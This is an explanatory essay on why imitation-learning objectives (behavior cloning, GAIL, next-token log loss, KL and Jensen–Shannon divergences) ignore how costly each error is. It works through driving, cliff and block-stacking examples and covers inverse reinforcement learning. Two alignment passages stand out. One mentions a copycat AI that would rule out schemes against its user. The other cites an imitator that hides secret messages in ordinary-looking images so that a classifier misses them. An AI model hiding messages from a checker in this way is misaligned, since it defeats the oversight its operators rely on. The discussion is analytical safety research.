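# Why objectives that match human behavior ignore which mistakes matter most

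## Imitation training and the cost of a mistake

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act from recorded examples of someone else acting, usually a person. Engineers use it to train robots and self-driving cars. Language models start the same way, by learning to continue text as human writers did. In each case, training scores the system on how closely its behavior matches the human's, regardless of how much harm a mismatch would do. If a car drives half a meter to the right of where a human driver would, the error counts the same on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist.

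### A car trained on human driving

One of the earliest successes of imitation learning was ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University driving project described in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a survey of the field by Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018). Its tiny neural network, with a 30-by-32 grid of inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs, learned to turn images into driving actions and eventually drove across North America. Networks are now far larger, but most developers still begin by copying people. According to *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), they usually train a network to imitate logged human driving, on the order of hundreds of thousands of hours of it, and then fine-tune it in some way.

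In the car example, the demonstrator is the person whose driving the system copies. At every moment the car is in a situation (researchers usually say "state"), which includes its speed, the road ahead and whoever else is on it. It takes an action, such as a steering angle and an amount of brake pressure. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A human driver also has a policy in this sense, but nobody can write it down, and the logs contain only samples from it. An episode is one drive from start to finish.

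An action's cost is a number that measures the harm it does. Keeping to the lane might have zero cost, a jerky stop a small cost, and hitting a pedestrian an enormous one. A severe error is one with a very high cost. The harm often comes well after the action that led to it. For example, a driver who enters a bend too fast has not yet hurt anyone. Researchers therefore also use an action's cost-to-go, which is the total expected cost from that action onward, given a stated policy for the later steps. Entering the bend too fast has a modest cost-to-go if an expert takes the wheel immediately, and a much larger one if a novice keeps driving.

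### Three ways to copy people

Behavior cloning is the simplest method. Developers record the situations a demonstrator met and the action the demonstrator took in each, then train a network to predict the action from the situation. The recordings contain only situations that the demonstrator got into. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that once the network is driving a car, its own small errors carry the car into situations that nobody recorded, where the network is likely to make larger errors. Low prediction error on held-out recordings is therefore not sufficient for good driving, though it is necessary.

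*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method, known as GAIL, that compares behavior over whole drives. It is designed for a learner that has samples of a demonstrator's behavior but cannot ask for more and receives no reward signal. The learner practices, typically in a simulator. A second network, the classifier, receives pairs of situations and actions from both the learner and the demonstrator, and learns to tell the two sources apart. The learner then changes its policy so that its pairs look more like the demonstrator's. The two networks keep training against each other until, ideally, the classifier can do no better than guess. A car that drifts out of its lane ends up in situations that the human seldom entered, so the classifier can detect the difference. The classifier's output acts as a penalty during training, but it penalizes looking unlike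 the demonstrator and need not reflect injury or damage.

Language models learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrator is everyone whose writing went into the training data. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one the human wrote. Developers often use the same objective afterwards on a smaller set of examples written for a particular task.

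These methods fail in different ways, even before we consider how much each mistake matters. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), compares the adversarial approach with one that, like next-token prediction, scores the probability given to the human's actual answer. An adversarial classifier can detect that humans always solve a certain puzzle and the imitator never does, which is hard to see from a probability score. But it can also miss an important difference that is well hidden, because an error's importance doesn't determine how easy it is to detect. The page's example is an imitator that produces ordinary-looking photographs of cat drawings with secret messages encoded in them.

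All three methods use uniform matching, which means they train a policy to resemble the demonstrator without using any information about how much harm an error would do. The numerical penalty can still vary between errors. In behavior cloning with a distance-based score, for example, a ten-degree steering error gets a larger penalty than a one-degree error. But the penalty depends on distance, frequency, or probability, so it would be the same if the ten-degree error pointed toward a crowd.

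### Why leave the costs out?

Training objectives leave out the costs of different mistakes mostly because nobody knows how to write those costs down. A full cost function for driving would have to specify how a minute's delay compares with a one-in-a-thousand chance of scraping a parked car, and how bad it is to brake hard for what is probably a plastic bag. Drivers make these tradeoffs all the time without putting numbers on them. Osa and colleagues give driving and knot-tying as tasks that people can readily demonstrate but for which a reward is hard to define by hand, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. In *How common is imitation?*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2016) observed that across machine learning, it is already difficult to define rewards that produce a particular behavior outside very simple and well-defined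 domains. Christiano also pointed out that imitation is far more common than the label suggests, since translation systems copy human translators and object recognition systems copy the people who labeled the pictures.

Demonstrations are plentiful, and learning from them reduces trial and error. Osa and colleagues cite theoretical work in which imitation can exponentially reduce the number of samples a learner needs, compared with learning from rewards alone. Imitation also means that a self-driving car doesn't have to crash on public roads to learn about collisions.

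*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes driving recordings in which successful maneuvers are abundant but safety-critical failures and recoveries are comparatively scarce. A recording shows one good action for a given scene, but little about what would have happened if the driver had acted slightly differently. A path geometrically close to the human's may still be unsafe.

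Leaving the severity of mistakes out of the objective would do no harm if the car copied the human driver exactly. Suppose it gave every action the same probability as the human does in every situation, with the same kind of vehicle and the same view of the road. It would then crash exactly as often and as badly as the human, so the omission would make it neither better nor worse than the driver it copied. The omission matters when the match is imperfect, because something then has to determine where the errors occur.

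### Three statements of the complaint

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use the example of a car near a cliff to show a weakness in methods like DAgger, an interactive relative of behavior cloning that deals with compounding errors. In DAgger, the learner drives, the demonstrator supplies the correct action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. This fills in situations missing from the original recordings. But DAgger also counts every disagreement with the demonstrator equally, which can go badly wrong near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the demonstrator can do nothing useful and simply chooses to go straight, which the learner can easily copy.

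In a hypothetical drive of 1,000 decisions along a cliff road, suppose the learner lacks the skill to copy the human driver perfectly. One policy stays on the road but disagrees with the human 50 times. Another drives off the cliff at the first decision, which counts as one disagreement, and then agrees with the human on the other 999 decisions even though the car has already left the road. A method that minimizes the number of disagreements would select the second policy.

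Ross and Bagnell offered the cliff as a thought experiment and said only that such methods "may" learn the bad policy. The exact failure also requires a method that collects the demonstrator's answers in situations the learner has created. Plain behavior cloning has no recordings from below the cliff, so it can't gain easy agreements there. Their broader claim still applies to it. They argued that a method that measures only agreement with a demonstrator, and ignores the long-term cost of different errors, may trade off inevitable mistakes poorly. The bad policy can look better only when some mistakes are inevitable, because a learner able to copy the driver along the whole road would have no disagreements and would stay on it. Ross and Bagnell thought that even a crude estimate of cost-to-go could help, such as the fact that driving off a cliff has a very high cost, and they built an algorithm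 around the idea.

Christiano came to the same difficulty from an interest in safety. His Arbital essay *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does that. Such a system is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do," which would rule out elaborate schemes against its user and most other catastrophes. Christiano thought that several common objections could be met. If it is unclear what a human would do in the AI's position, the human could operate the machine by remote control. If the human is not good enough at the task, other AI systems could help during the demonstration.

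Christiano could not resolve the objection that people and machines have different abilities, so most realistic systems will be unable to mimic a person exactly in any rich domain. The "best" imitation can then be a poor way of doing the task. In his example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a human who mostly succeeds, but under many natural definitions of the closest match, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. Similarly, suppose the car's brakes are weaker than those of the demonstrator's vehicle, so it cannot make the late, firm stops in the recordings. Braking earlier would be sensible, but the human never did that, so a score for resemblance gives the car no credit for it. Christiano concluded that imitation no longer guarantees that the system will never do what the user wouldn't do, and that the outcome depends on how the system approximates an objective it cannot meet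 exactly.

In a follow-up essay, Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed avoiding this problem without giving up imitation by having the human do the task in a way the machine can copy. In the car example, the demonstrator would brake early on purpose. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, jessicat (2016) suggested scoring rules that emphasize the aspects of behavior people care about most, but said it was unclear whether such an imitator would be safe, since it might be acting dangerously wherever it doesn't act as a human would.

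*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines several arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and argues that they fail. That may well be right, but the complaint here would still hold, because it concerns ordinary, imperfect imitators and harms much smaller than extinction. An example is a car that copies human driving well on the highway and badly at crossings.

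In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a project at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. The usual approach was to maximize the likelihood of human-written summaries. They objected that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Suppose a human summary reads "the landlord kept the deposit." One model leans toward "retained" in place of "kept," and another leans toward "returned." If both assign the same probability to "kept," they receive the same penalty at that word, although only the second is inclined to say something false.

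Stiennon and colleagues named two other, separate causes of trouble. Likelihood training pushes a model to reproduce the low-quality summaries in its data, so even an exact copy would preserve the demonstrators' faults. Quality can also fall when a model writes at length from its own earlier output, much as the car drifts out of the recorded situations. They regarded invented facts in summaries as fairly low-risk and easy to spot, but expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to become subtler and more safety-critical. Their remedy was to train on human judgments of which summary was better.

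In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint, that standard behavior cloning treats all demonstrated situations as equally important. When a robot arm stacks cubes, a small error while it lines up with a cube can ruin the grasp, but it can often recover from a similar error during the earlier reach. The lining-up phase is a critical state, a situation in which a small error in the action greatly worsens the later outcome. Driving developers have partly accepted this criticism in practice. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) separates training that optimizes similarity to human driving from a later stage that optimizes explicit safety objectives, with particular attention to rare events.

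Some mismatch between the learner and the demonstrator is almost unavoidable. There may be too few recordings, or training may settle on a mediocre policy. The problem may also be misspecified, meaning that the learner can't represent or carry out the demonstrator's policy, as with the weak brakes. Two cars can then earn the same score for resemblance even if one's errors are scattered along empty highway and the other's are concentrated at pedestrian crossings, so the objective gives no reason to prefer the safer car.

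## What each matching objective charges for an error

A training objective penalizes some of an imitator's mistakes much less than others. The penalty can depend on how common the situation is, how improbable the policy made the human's action, how far the policy's action is from the human's, or how easily a classifier detects the difference. The objective's formula determines which of these factors count and how much.

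### Scoring one action at a time

When a policy chooses among distinct actions, behavior cloning usually scores it with the log loss. If the demonstrator took action a in situation s, and the policy π gave that action the probability π(a | s), then

log loss = −ln π(a | s)

Training minimizes the average of this number over the recorded steps. The unit is the nat, meaning the logarithm is natural. A policy that gave the human's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats on that step. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the policy gave the human's action a probability of zero.

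The penalty for an error therefore depends on how improbable the policy made the human's action and on how often the situation occurs in the recordings. The wrong actions don't appear in the formula, so in the landlord's deposit example, the model leaning toward "returned" received the same penalty as the one leaning toward "retained."

For an action that is a number, such as a steering angle, developers often use squared error instead:

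squared error = (human's action − policy's action)²

Under squared error, a ten-degree error adds a hundred times as much to the loss as a one-degree error. Squared error is a special case of log loss. If the policy's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width centered on its prediction, the log loss equals the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. Common situations still count for more than rare ones, but the human's action is now less probable under the policy the farther it is from the prediction.

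An objective that measures distance from the human's actions can favor a dangerous action over a safe one. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) describe a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A cloned policy that models steering as a fixed-width bell curve steers between the two and hits the obstacle. If the driver steers 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half, a policy that goes straight is always 20 degrees off, so its average squared error is 400. A policy that always goes left is exactly right half the time and 40 degrees off the rest, so its average squared error is 800. The policy that hits the obstacle therefore has half the error of the one that passes it safely.

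Language models use the log loss at every token. For a text of T tokens,

loss per token = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over every position t. Halving the probability of the human's token adds 0.69 nats at that position, whether the token is a comma or the word "not." A confusion that matters in one document out of a million has almost no effect on the average, however much it matters there.

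### Two directions of mismatch

These losses compare the policy with one recorded action at a time. Averaged over many recordings, they measure a mismatch between two probability distributions. Call the demonstrator's distribution p and the learner's q. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

forward KL = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

reverse KL = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

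Here x can be an action, a situation-action pair, or a whole episode. Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the demonstrator's and learner's distributions are identical, and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over what the demonstrator does, and reverse KL over what the learner does.

In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) showed that the log loss of behavior cloning is a forward KL divergence plus a constant. The KL divergence compares the two action distributions in each situation and averages over the situations the demonstrator encountered. The constant is the demonstrator's unpredictability, which training can't change. The same algebra applies to next-token prediction, where the demonstrations are text.

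Forward KL is infinite if the learner never does something that the demonstrator sometimes does. It penalizes actions the demonstrator never takes only indirectly, because any probability the learner gives them is taken away from the demonstrator's actions. Reverse KL is infinite if the learner ever does something the demonstrator never does, but it has no separate penalty for leaving out some of the demonstrator's behavior.

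Ke and colleagues tested the consequences on a toy problem with three actions. The demonstrator picks the first two equally often and never picks the third. The learner can follow only three policies: always take the first action, always take the second, or mix all three. Minimizing forward KL selects the mixture. Even if the mixture took the third action 98% of the time, its forward KL would be only 3.9 nats, whereas always taking the first action gives an infinite forward KL. Minimizing reverse KL selects one of the two single-action policies, each of which has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats.

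If the third action means driving into a tree, reverse KL gives the better result. Ke and colleagues recommend it for this reason, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) likewise describes forward KL's averaging as potentially dangerous and reverse KL's behavior as safer. The argument is that reverse KL keeps the learner close to what the demonstrator did. This works well for the tree, which the demonstrator never hits, but the argument is weaker when the demonstrator sometimes fails, as with the block-stacking robot discussed below.

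### What GAIL's classifier penalizes

GAIL compares how often the learner and the demonstrator produce each pair of a situation and an action, with later steps counting for somewhat less. Ho and Ermon write its objective as a contest in which the classifier D maximizes, and the policy π minimizes,

E_learner[ln D(s, a)] + E_demonstrator[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

E is an average over one party's behavior, and D(s, a) is the classifier's probability that the pair came from the learner. H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets how much training rewards that randomness. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on eight of their nine simulated tasks, so on those eight the training reward came only from the classifier.

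The best possible classifier gives each pair the probability

D = learner's frequency / (learner's frequency + demonstrator's frequency)

With that classifier in place, the first two terms reduce to a third measure of mismatch, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL(p ‖ m) is the forward formula with m in place of q, and KL(q ‖ m) compares the learner with the same average. JS is symmetric and always finite, ranging from zero for identical behavior to ln 2 (about 0.693 nats) for behavior with nothing in common. The classifier's two terms add up to twice JS minus ln 4, the constant shift that *f-GAIL* (2020) mentions. Ho and Ermon's definition omits the two factors of one half, so their values are double those here.

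*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) points out that the link to Jensen-Shannon divergence holds exactly for a classifier of unlimited capacity. A real classifier has limited size and data, so it misses some errors, and the objective does not penalize them.

Even with an ideal classifier, the penalty for an action depends only on the density ratio, which is the learner's probability of a behavior divided by the demonstrator's. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared GAIL with two related methods that use the same kind of classifier, one minimizing reverse KL and the other forward KL. The table shows each method's penalty at four density ratios, using Ho and Ermon's version for GAIL. Lower numbers are better for the learner.

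| Density ratio | Reverse KL version | GAIL | Forward KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.40 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.30 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −0.001 | −0.007 |

Suppose a human driver swerves across the center line once in a million steps and the learner does it once in a thousand, a learner-to-human ratio of 1,000. The reverse KL version penalizes this heavily. The forward KL version hardly penalizes it and focuses on behavior that the human shows more often than the learner. GAIL's penalty is capped at zero, only 0.69 nats above its value for perfectly matched behavior. Ghasemipour and colleagues write the GAIL signal in another common form, where the penalty keeps growing with the ratio. In every version, a needless flash of the turn signal with the same ratio would get exactly the same penalty as the swerve.

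The direction of KL may matter less than whether the objective compares situations. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the forward and reverse versions both far outperformed behavior cloning on four simulated walking and running robots. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62 on average, the reverse version 8,043 and the forward version 7,924. They concluded that most of the gain came from matching situations as well as actions. Their demonstrators had no clearly distinct ways of doing the task, so the experiment doesn't show which direction is better when demonstrators can pass an obstacle on the left or right.

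These scores are also averages, and a good average can hide rare disasters. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) found that GAIL policies on several similar tasks had very bad episodes more often than the demonstrators did.

### A rare hazard and a common slip

An example shows how far these penalties can diverge from the harm an error causes. Suppose a car meets a hazard, such as a child stepping off a curb, in one of every 10,000 time steps. The human driver is deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in a given situation, and they brake for the hazard.

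Policy A matches the human perfectly on ordinary steps but fails to brake in 5% of hazards. Policy B always brakes for the hazard, but on each ordinary step it has a 0.1% chance of a harmless slip, such as drifting a few centimeters within its lane. Their average log losses are

A: 0.0001 × (−ln 0.95) ≈ 0.000005 nats per step

B: 0.9999 × (−ln 0.999) ≈ 0.001 nats per step

Policy A comes out ahead by a factor of about 195. Now let a crash cost 1,000,000 and a slip cost 1, and suppose that every failure to brake causes a crash:

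A: 0.0001 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 5 per step

B: 0.9999 × 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001 per step

Policy A is about 5,000 times as harmful as policy B. A crashes once every 200,000 steps, while B slips about 200 times in the same number of steps and hurts nobody. The log loss ranks A as better, which would be correct only if a crash were less than about 200 times as bad as a slip.

Even if policy A failed to brake in 99.99% of hazards, its loss would be about 0.0009 nats per step, still lower than B's. It would do worse than B only if it braked in fewer than about one hazard in 22,000. The penalty grows without limit as a policy comes closer to ruling out the human's action, but by the time it raises A's loss above B's, A would almost never brake for the child.

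The other objectives do little better. Assuming an error doesn't change the situations that follow, the Jensen–Shannon divergence also favors A, by a factor of about 196. Reverse KL can't rank the two policies because each sometimes does something the human never does, which makes it infinite for both. Squared error would rank them correctly if failing to brake were more than about 14 times as far from the human's action as the slip was, but that would be luck, since some fatal errors differ from the human's action by only a few degrees of steering.

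A crash does change what follows, and GAIL's penalty can reflect that, while cloning's can't. If each crash left the simulated car in wreckage for around 200 steps, A would spend about as much time as B doing things no human does, and the two penalties would be roughly equal. A simulator that starts a new drive immediately after the crash would remove most of that evidence. So GAIL's penalty depends on how long the aftermath lasts and how unusual it looks, which may have little to do with whether anyone was hurt.

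The numbers are invented, and a policy that made neither error would have a lower log loss than both policies. But a learner that can't fix everything lowers its loss far more by reducing the slips than by attending to the child.

### A robot that copies only the failures

Policy A fails because the dangerous situation is rare. Christiano's block-stacking robot shows that a matching objective can also select the wrong behavior for the whole task. In the full version of the example, on Arbital, the human stacks the blocks in about three seconds in 95% of attempts. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the human does.

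Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would choose the slow robot. To work out how the matching objectives score the two robots, suppose each attempt ends in fast success, slow success or failure. The human's probabilities for these outcomes are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot that always fails has probabilities 0, 0 and 1, and the one that always stacks slowly has 0, 1 and 0.

Under reverse KL, the penalty for always failing is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. The penalty for slow success is infinite, because the human never succeeds slowly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.593 nats for always failing and 0.693 for slow success, which is the maximum because the robot and the human never do the same thing. Mixing any share of slow successes in with the failures raises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the best-scoring robot fails every time.

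Forward KL is infinite for both robots because neither ever produces a fast success. To compare them, we can give each robot at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of every outcome. Forward KL is then about 6.36 nats for the robot that always fails and about 6.71 nats for the one that succeeds slowly. Missing the fast successes adds the same amount for both robots, but the failing robot scores better because the human failed the other 5% of the time.

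Christiano also observed that failing makes the robot as hard as possible to tell from the human. Failing has only a tiny advantage over being slow, but that is enough to determine which behavior scores best. If the best possible classifier saw a single attempt, equally likely to come from the human or the robot, it would be right 97.5% of the time with the failing robot and every time with the slow one.

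This result is a problem for the argument that reverse KL is safe because it keeps to what the demonstrator has done. The robot does this by dropping the blocks, the only thing the human did that it can reproduce.

### How the comparison describes an outcome

The calculation treats fast success, slow success and failure as equally different from one another, and it treats the robot's failures as identical to the human's. KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence compare only the probabilities of labels that someone has to choose, so neither accounts for a ten-second success being nearly as good as a three-second one.

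Suppose an engineer records only whether the blocks ended up stacked. The human now succeeds 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time, and the slow robot succeeds every time. The verdict reverses under all three measures:

| Measure (nats) | Always fails | Always stacks slowly, speed recorded | Always stacks slowly, speed ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 3.00 | infinite | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.593 | 0.693 | 0.018 |
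| Forward KL with a 0.001 floor | 6.36 | 6.71 | 0.15 |

A lemma in the appendix of Ke and colleagues' paper explains part of this. Discarding information about the outcomes can lower these divergences but never raise them. Merging fast and slow success into one outcome doesn't change the failing robot's scores, because that robot never succeeds. For the slow robot, merging them removes the main difference from the human.

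The same lemma implies that comparing situations and actions one pair at a time, as GAIL does, never gives a larger divergence than comparing whole episodes. Christiano's three outcomes describe whole episodes, so they don't establish what a GAIL-trained robot would do. If the recorded situations include the arm's speed, slow stacking looks wrong at nearly every step. If they include only the arrangement of the blocks and which one the arm is holding, a slow robot might pass through much the same sequence as the human and look similar. Behavior cloning with squared error could also work, since the robot's closest match to a fast movement may be the same movement at its top speed. Christiano claimed only that failure is the best imitation under "many natural definitions," and that seems right.

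Even when it ignores speed, the objective still rewards matching the human rather than succeeding. A robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time and drops the blocks the other 5% now gets the best possible score, because it drops them exactly as often as the human does. The robot that never drops them scores slightly worse because it fails less often than the human.

A less drastic option is to keep the three outcomes and state how far apart they are. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a variant of GAIL that replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which can be understood as the least total distance probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose slow success is one unit from fast success, and failure is d units from both. The Wasserstein distance from the human's behavior is then 0.95d for a robot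 that always fails and 0.95 + 0.05d for one that always succeeds slowly. The slow robot is closer to the human whenever d is greater than about 1.06, so failure needs to be only slightly farther from fast success than slow success is. But if the engineer measured distance by elapsed time, a collapse after three seconds would be closer to the human's usual attempt than a ten-second success, and the robot would go back to dropping blocks.

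Both remedies depend on a judgment about which differences matter, made when choosing the labels or distances, and that judgment is already a crude statement of how bad each error is. The scoring rules that jessicat suggested do something similar, for example by combining the probability a system gives to the human's actions with how well its averages and other summary statistics match the human's.

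Christiano's own proposal is to change the demonstrations instead, so that the human does the task in a way the machine can copy. If the human takes ten seconds over the blocks, the robot can match both the successes and the failures, and all three divergences fall to zero. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests that researchers already do something like this implicitly when they choose which tasks to demonstrate. The proposal requires a method that both the human and the machine can use, and there may not be one. In Christiano's example, a human who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl can both cross a room, but the machine can't copy any way the human has of crossing it.

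## How far a demonstrator's caution reveals the costs

The car that sometimes failed to brake for the child scored better on log loss because the hazard was rare and the formula contained no costs. But people take more care when more is at stake. Drivers often drift a few centimeters within the lane but almost never hit a child. If the recordings reflect how bad each error is, a system that copies them might learn the costs without anyone writing them down. This does happen for one kind of demonstrator and one direction of KL divergence.

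### A demonstrator who weighs every cost

Suppose the demonstrator's probability of taking an action falls exponentially as its cost-to-go rises:

p(a | s) = exp(−Q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s)

Q(s, a) is the action's cost-to-go if the demonstrator also makes the later decisions, and Z(s) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature τ sets how careless the demonstrator is. When τ is near zero, they almost always take the action with the lowest cost-to-go, and when it is high, they choose almost at random. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) derives this rule, in terms of rewards rather than costs, for someone who wants a low total cost but also values some variety in their actions. The cost-to-go then includes a credit for variety at later steps.

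Suppose that, compared with a smooth stop, a jerky stop costs 2τ more and hitting the child costs 20τ more. The driver then makes about 14 jerky stops for every 100 smooth ones, and hits the child about twice for every billion smooth stops.

Substituting the demonstrator's rule into the formula for reverse KL gives

reverse KL at s = E_π[Q(s, a)]/τ − H(π) + ln Z(s)

where H(π) is again the randomness of the learner's actions. The last term doesn't depend on the learner, so training minimizes the expected cost-to-go with a bonus for randomness. In the cost term, hitting the child counts ten times as much as the jerky stop, although nobody told the learner about either cost.

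Q at a single step is calculated as if the demonstrator drives from then on, so it assigns a low cost to a mistake that an expert could recover from. Adding up the reverse KL over every situation the learner gets into corrects this, because each later step at which the learner fails to recover adds its own penalty. The total equals the learner's expected cost divided by τ, minus the randomness of its actions, plus a constant. The learner is then solving the same problem as the demonstrator, and if it can't copy the demonstrator exactly, the objective steers it away from high-cost errors.

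### Lapses that ignore the stakes

The rule requires the driver's error rate to keep falling toward zero as the stakes rise, but real drivers get distracted. Suppose that 0.1% of the time the driver is looking at a phone and fails to brake no matter what is ahead. The probability of failing to brake then can't drop below 0.001, so the penalty for a policy that always fails to brake can't exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The table compares a driver who follows the exponential rule perfectly with one who follows it except during these lapses, when each can only brake or not brake.

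| Extra cost of not braking (units of τ) | Reverse KL for never braking, driver without lapses | Reverse KL for never braking, driver with 0.1% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 6.86 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 6.91 |

For mild errors the lapses make almost no difference. Above a cost of about 7, they hide nearly all of the remaining information about severity. A policy that fails to brake in 1% of hazards, ten times as often as this driver, has a reverse KL of only 0.014 nats per hazard, however bad the collision is.

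The human in the block-stacking example also breaks the rule. They dropped the blocks by accident in 5% of attempts, and never stacked them slowly because they could easily be fast. Anyone who assumed that these frequencies came from weighing costs would conclude that the human minds a slow success more than a collapsed pile.

The fixed lapse rate is a simplification, but error rates do depend on more than the stakes. In chess, where software can grade every move, players blunder more when they are short of time, according to research cited in *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026). Otter is a model that predicts human moves in online games, and giving it the time control and the player's remaining time raised its accuracy from 52.85% to 55.23%. One of the cited studies found that professionals short of time favored less risky moves, so time pressure doesn't eliminate caution. But a player can face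 the most important decision of a game with ten seconds left, and then high stakes coincide with a high error rate.

### Errors too rare to record

Even if the driver had no lapses, behavior cloning would make little use of their caution. It minimizes forward KL, which averages over the driver's actions instead of the learner's. Suppose a policy fails to brake in 1% of hazards and the driver almost never does. The forward KL is about 0.01 nats per hazard whether the penalty for a collision is 20 or 200. The reverse KL is 0.14 nats for a penalty of 20 and 1.94 for a penalty of 200.

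Reverse KL has its own practical difficulty, because it depends on the probabilities of actions that the driver almost never takes. At a cost of 20, the driver fails to brake once in roughly 485 million hazards. With one hazard every 10,000 steps and ten steps a second, developers would have to record about 135 million hours of driving to expect a single failure. A set of 300,000 hours would contain about a million hazards and almost certainly no failures. Developers could then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which means a cost of at least about 13, but they could not rule out a cost of 13 million.

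This estimate is optimistic because it treats every hazard as the same situation. Real scenes differ, and the recordings usually contain only one action per scene.

### Working backward from behavior to costs

Reinforcement learning starts from a cost function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that keeps the cost low. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and looks for a cost function that would explain it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng recommend it for tasks such as driving. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the method only has to find the weights.

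Ho and Ermon describe a common version, which chooses the cost function c that maximizes

(minimum over π of E_π[c] − H(π)) − E_demonstrator[c]

The part in parentheses is the best score any policy could achieve under c, counting randomness as a benefit. The search therefore favors a cost function that assigns low cost to the demonstrator's behavior and high cost to the alternatives. Developers can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy on that cost function.

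This does not settle the problem of the child at the curb, because it may not recover the true costs. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a large set of reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. If a driver always brakes for children, a cost of 1 for failing to brake explains this as well as a cost of 10 million. A cost of zero for everything also fits, since every action is then optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as much as possible. This convention produces a single answer but adds no evidence of how much the driver minds a collision.

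A demonstrator who follows the exponential rule reveals more, because the frequencies of their errors show how much worse one action is than another. Cao and colleagues proved that some ambiguity remains even if we know those frequencies perfectly. Written in terms of costs, their result is

c(s, a) = −τ ln p(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(next situation)]

γ is a discount factor, slightly below one, that makes later costs count for less, and E averages over the situations that might come next. V(s) is the cost-to-go from situation s before the driver has chosen an action. The frequencies are consistent with any function V, and each one gives a different cost function that produces exactly the same behavior.

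A demonstrator's caution does not reveal when the harm happens. Suppose a driver always slows down before a bend. They may be avoiding a crash further along, or they may dislike entering bends fast. Cao and colleagues note that many methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator. That assumption would place the whole cost at the entrance to the bend. They also prove that observing people with the same costs in two sufficiently different environments determines those costs up to a constant that has no effect on behavior.

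The ambiguity does little harm when the system only has to copy the driver on the same roads in the same car. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the ambiguity is low for demonstrators who follow the exponential rule, if developers use the recovered reward in the environment where they collected the demonstrations. If developers instead assume that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, more ambiguity remains, and the method has no robustness to errors in that assumption. But a car with weaker brakes is in a different environment, because the same action has different results. The inferred costs are therefore least certain when the car can't copy the human and has to find a safe alternative.

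### Guarding against the worst cost function

If the demonstrations leave many cost functions possible, a learner could try to do well under all of them. Ho and Ermon describe an older family of methods, called apprenticeship learning, that solves

minimize over π, maximize over c in C: E_π[c] − E_demonstrator[c]

where C is a class of candidate cost functions. The inner step finds the cost function under which the learner compares worst with the demonstrator, and the outer step improves the learner under that function. If no function in C makes the learner look worse than the demonstrator, and C contains the true cost function, then the learner is at least as good as the demonstrator at what really matters. GAIL replaces the fixed class with a penalty that allows any cost function with negative values but discourages some of them. The classifier's penalty serves as the cost.

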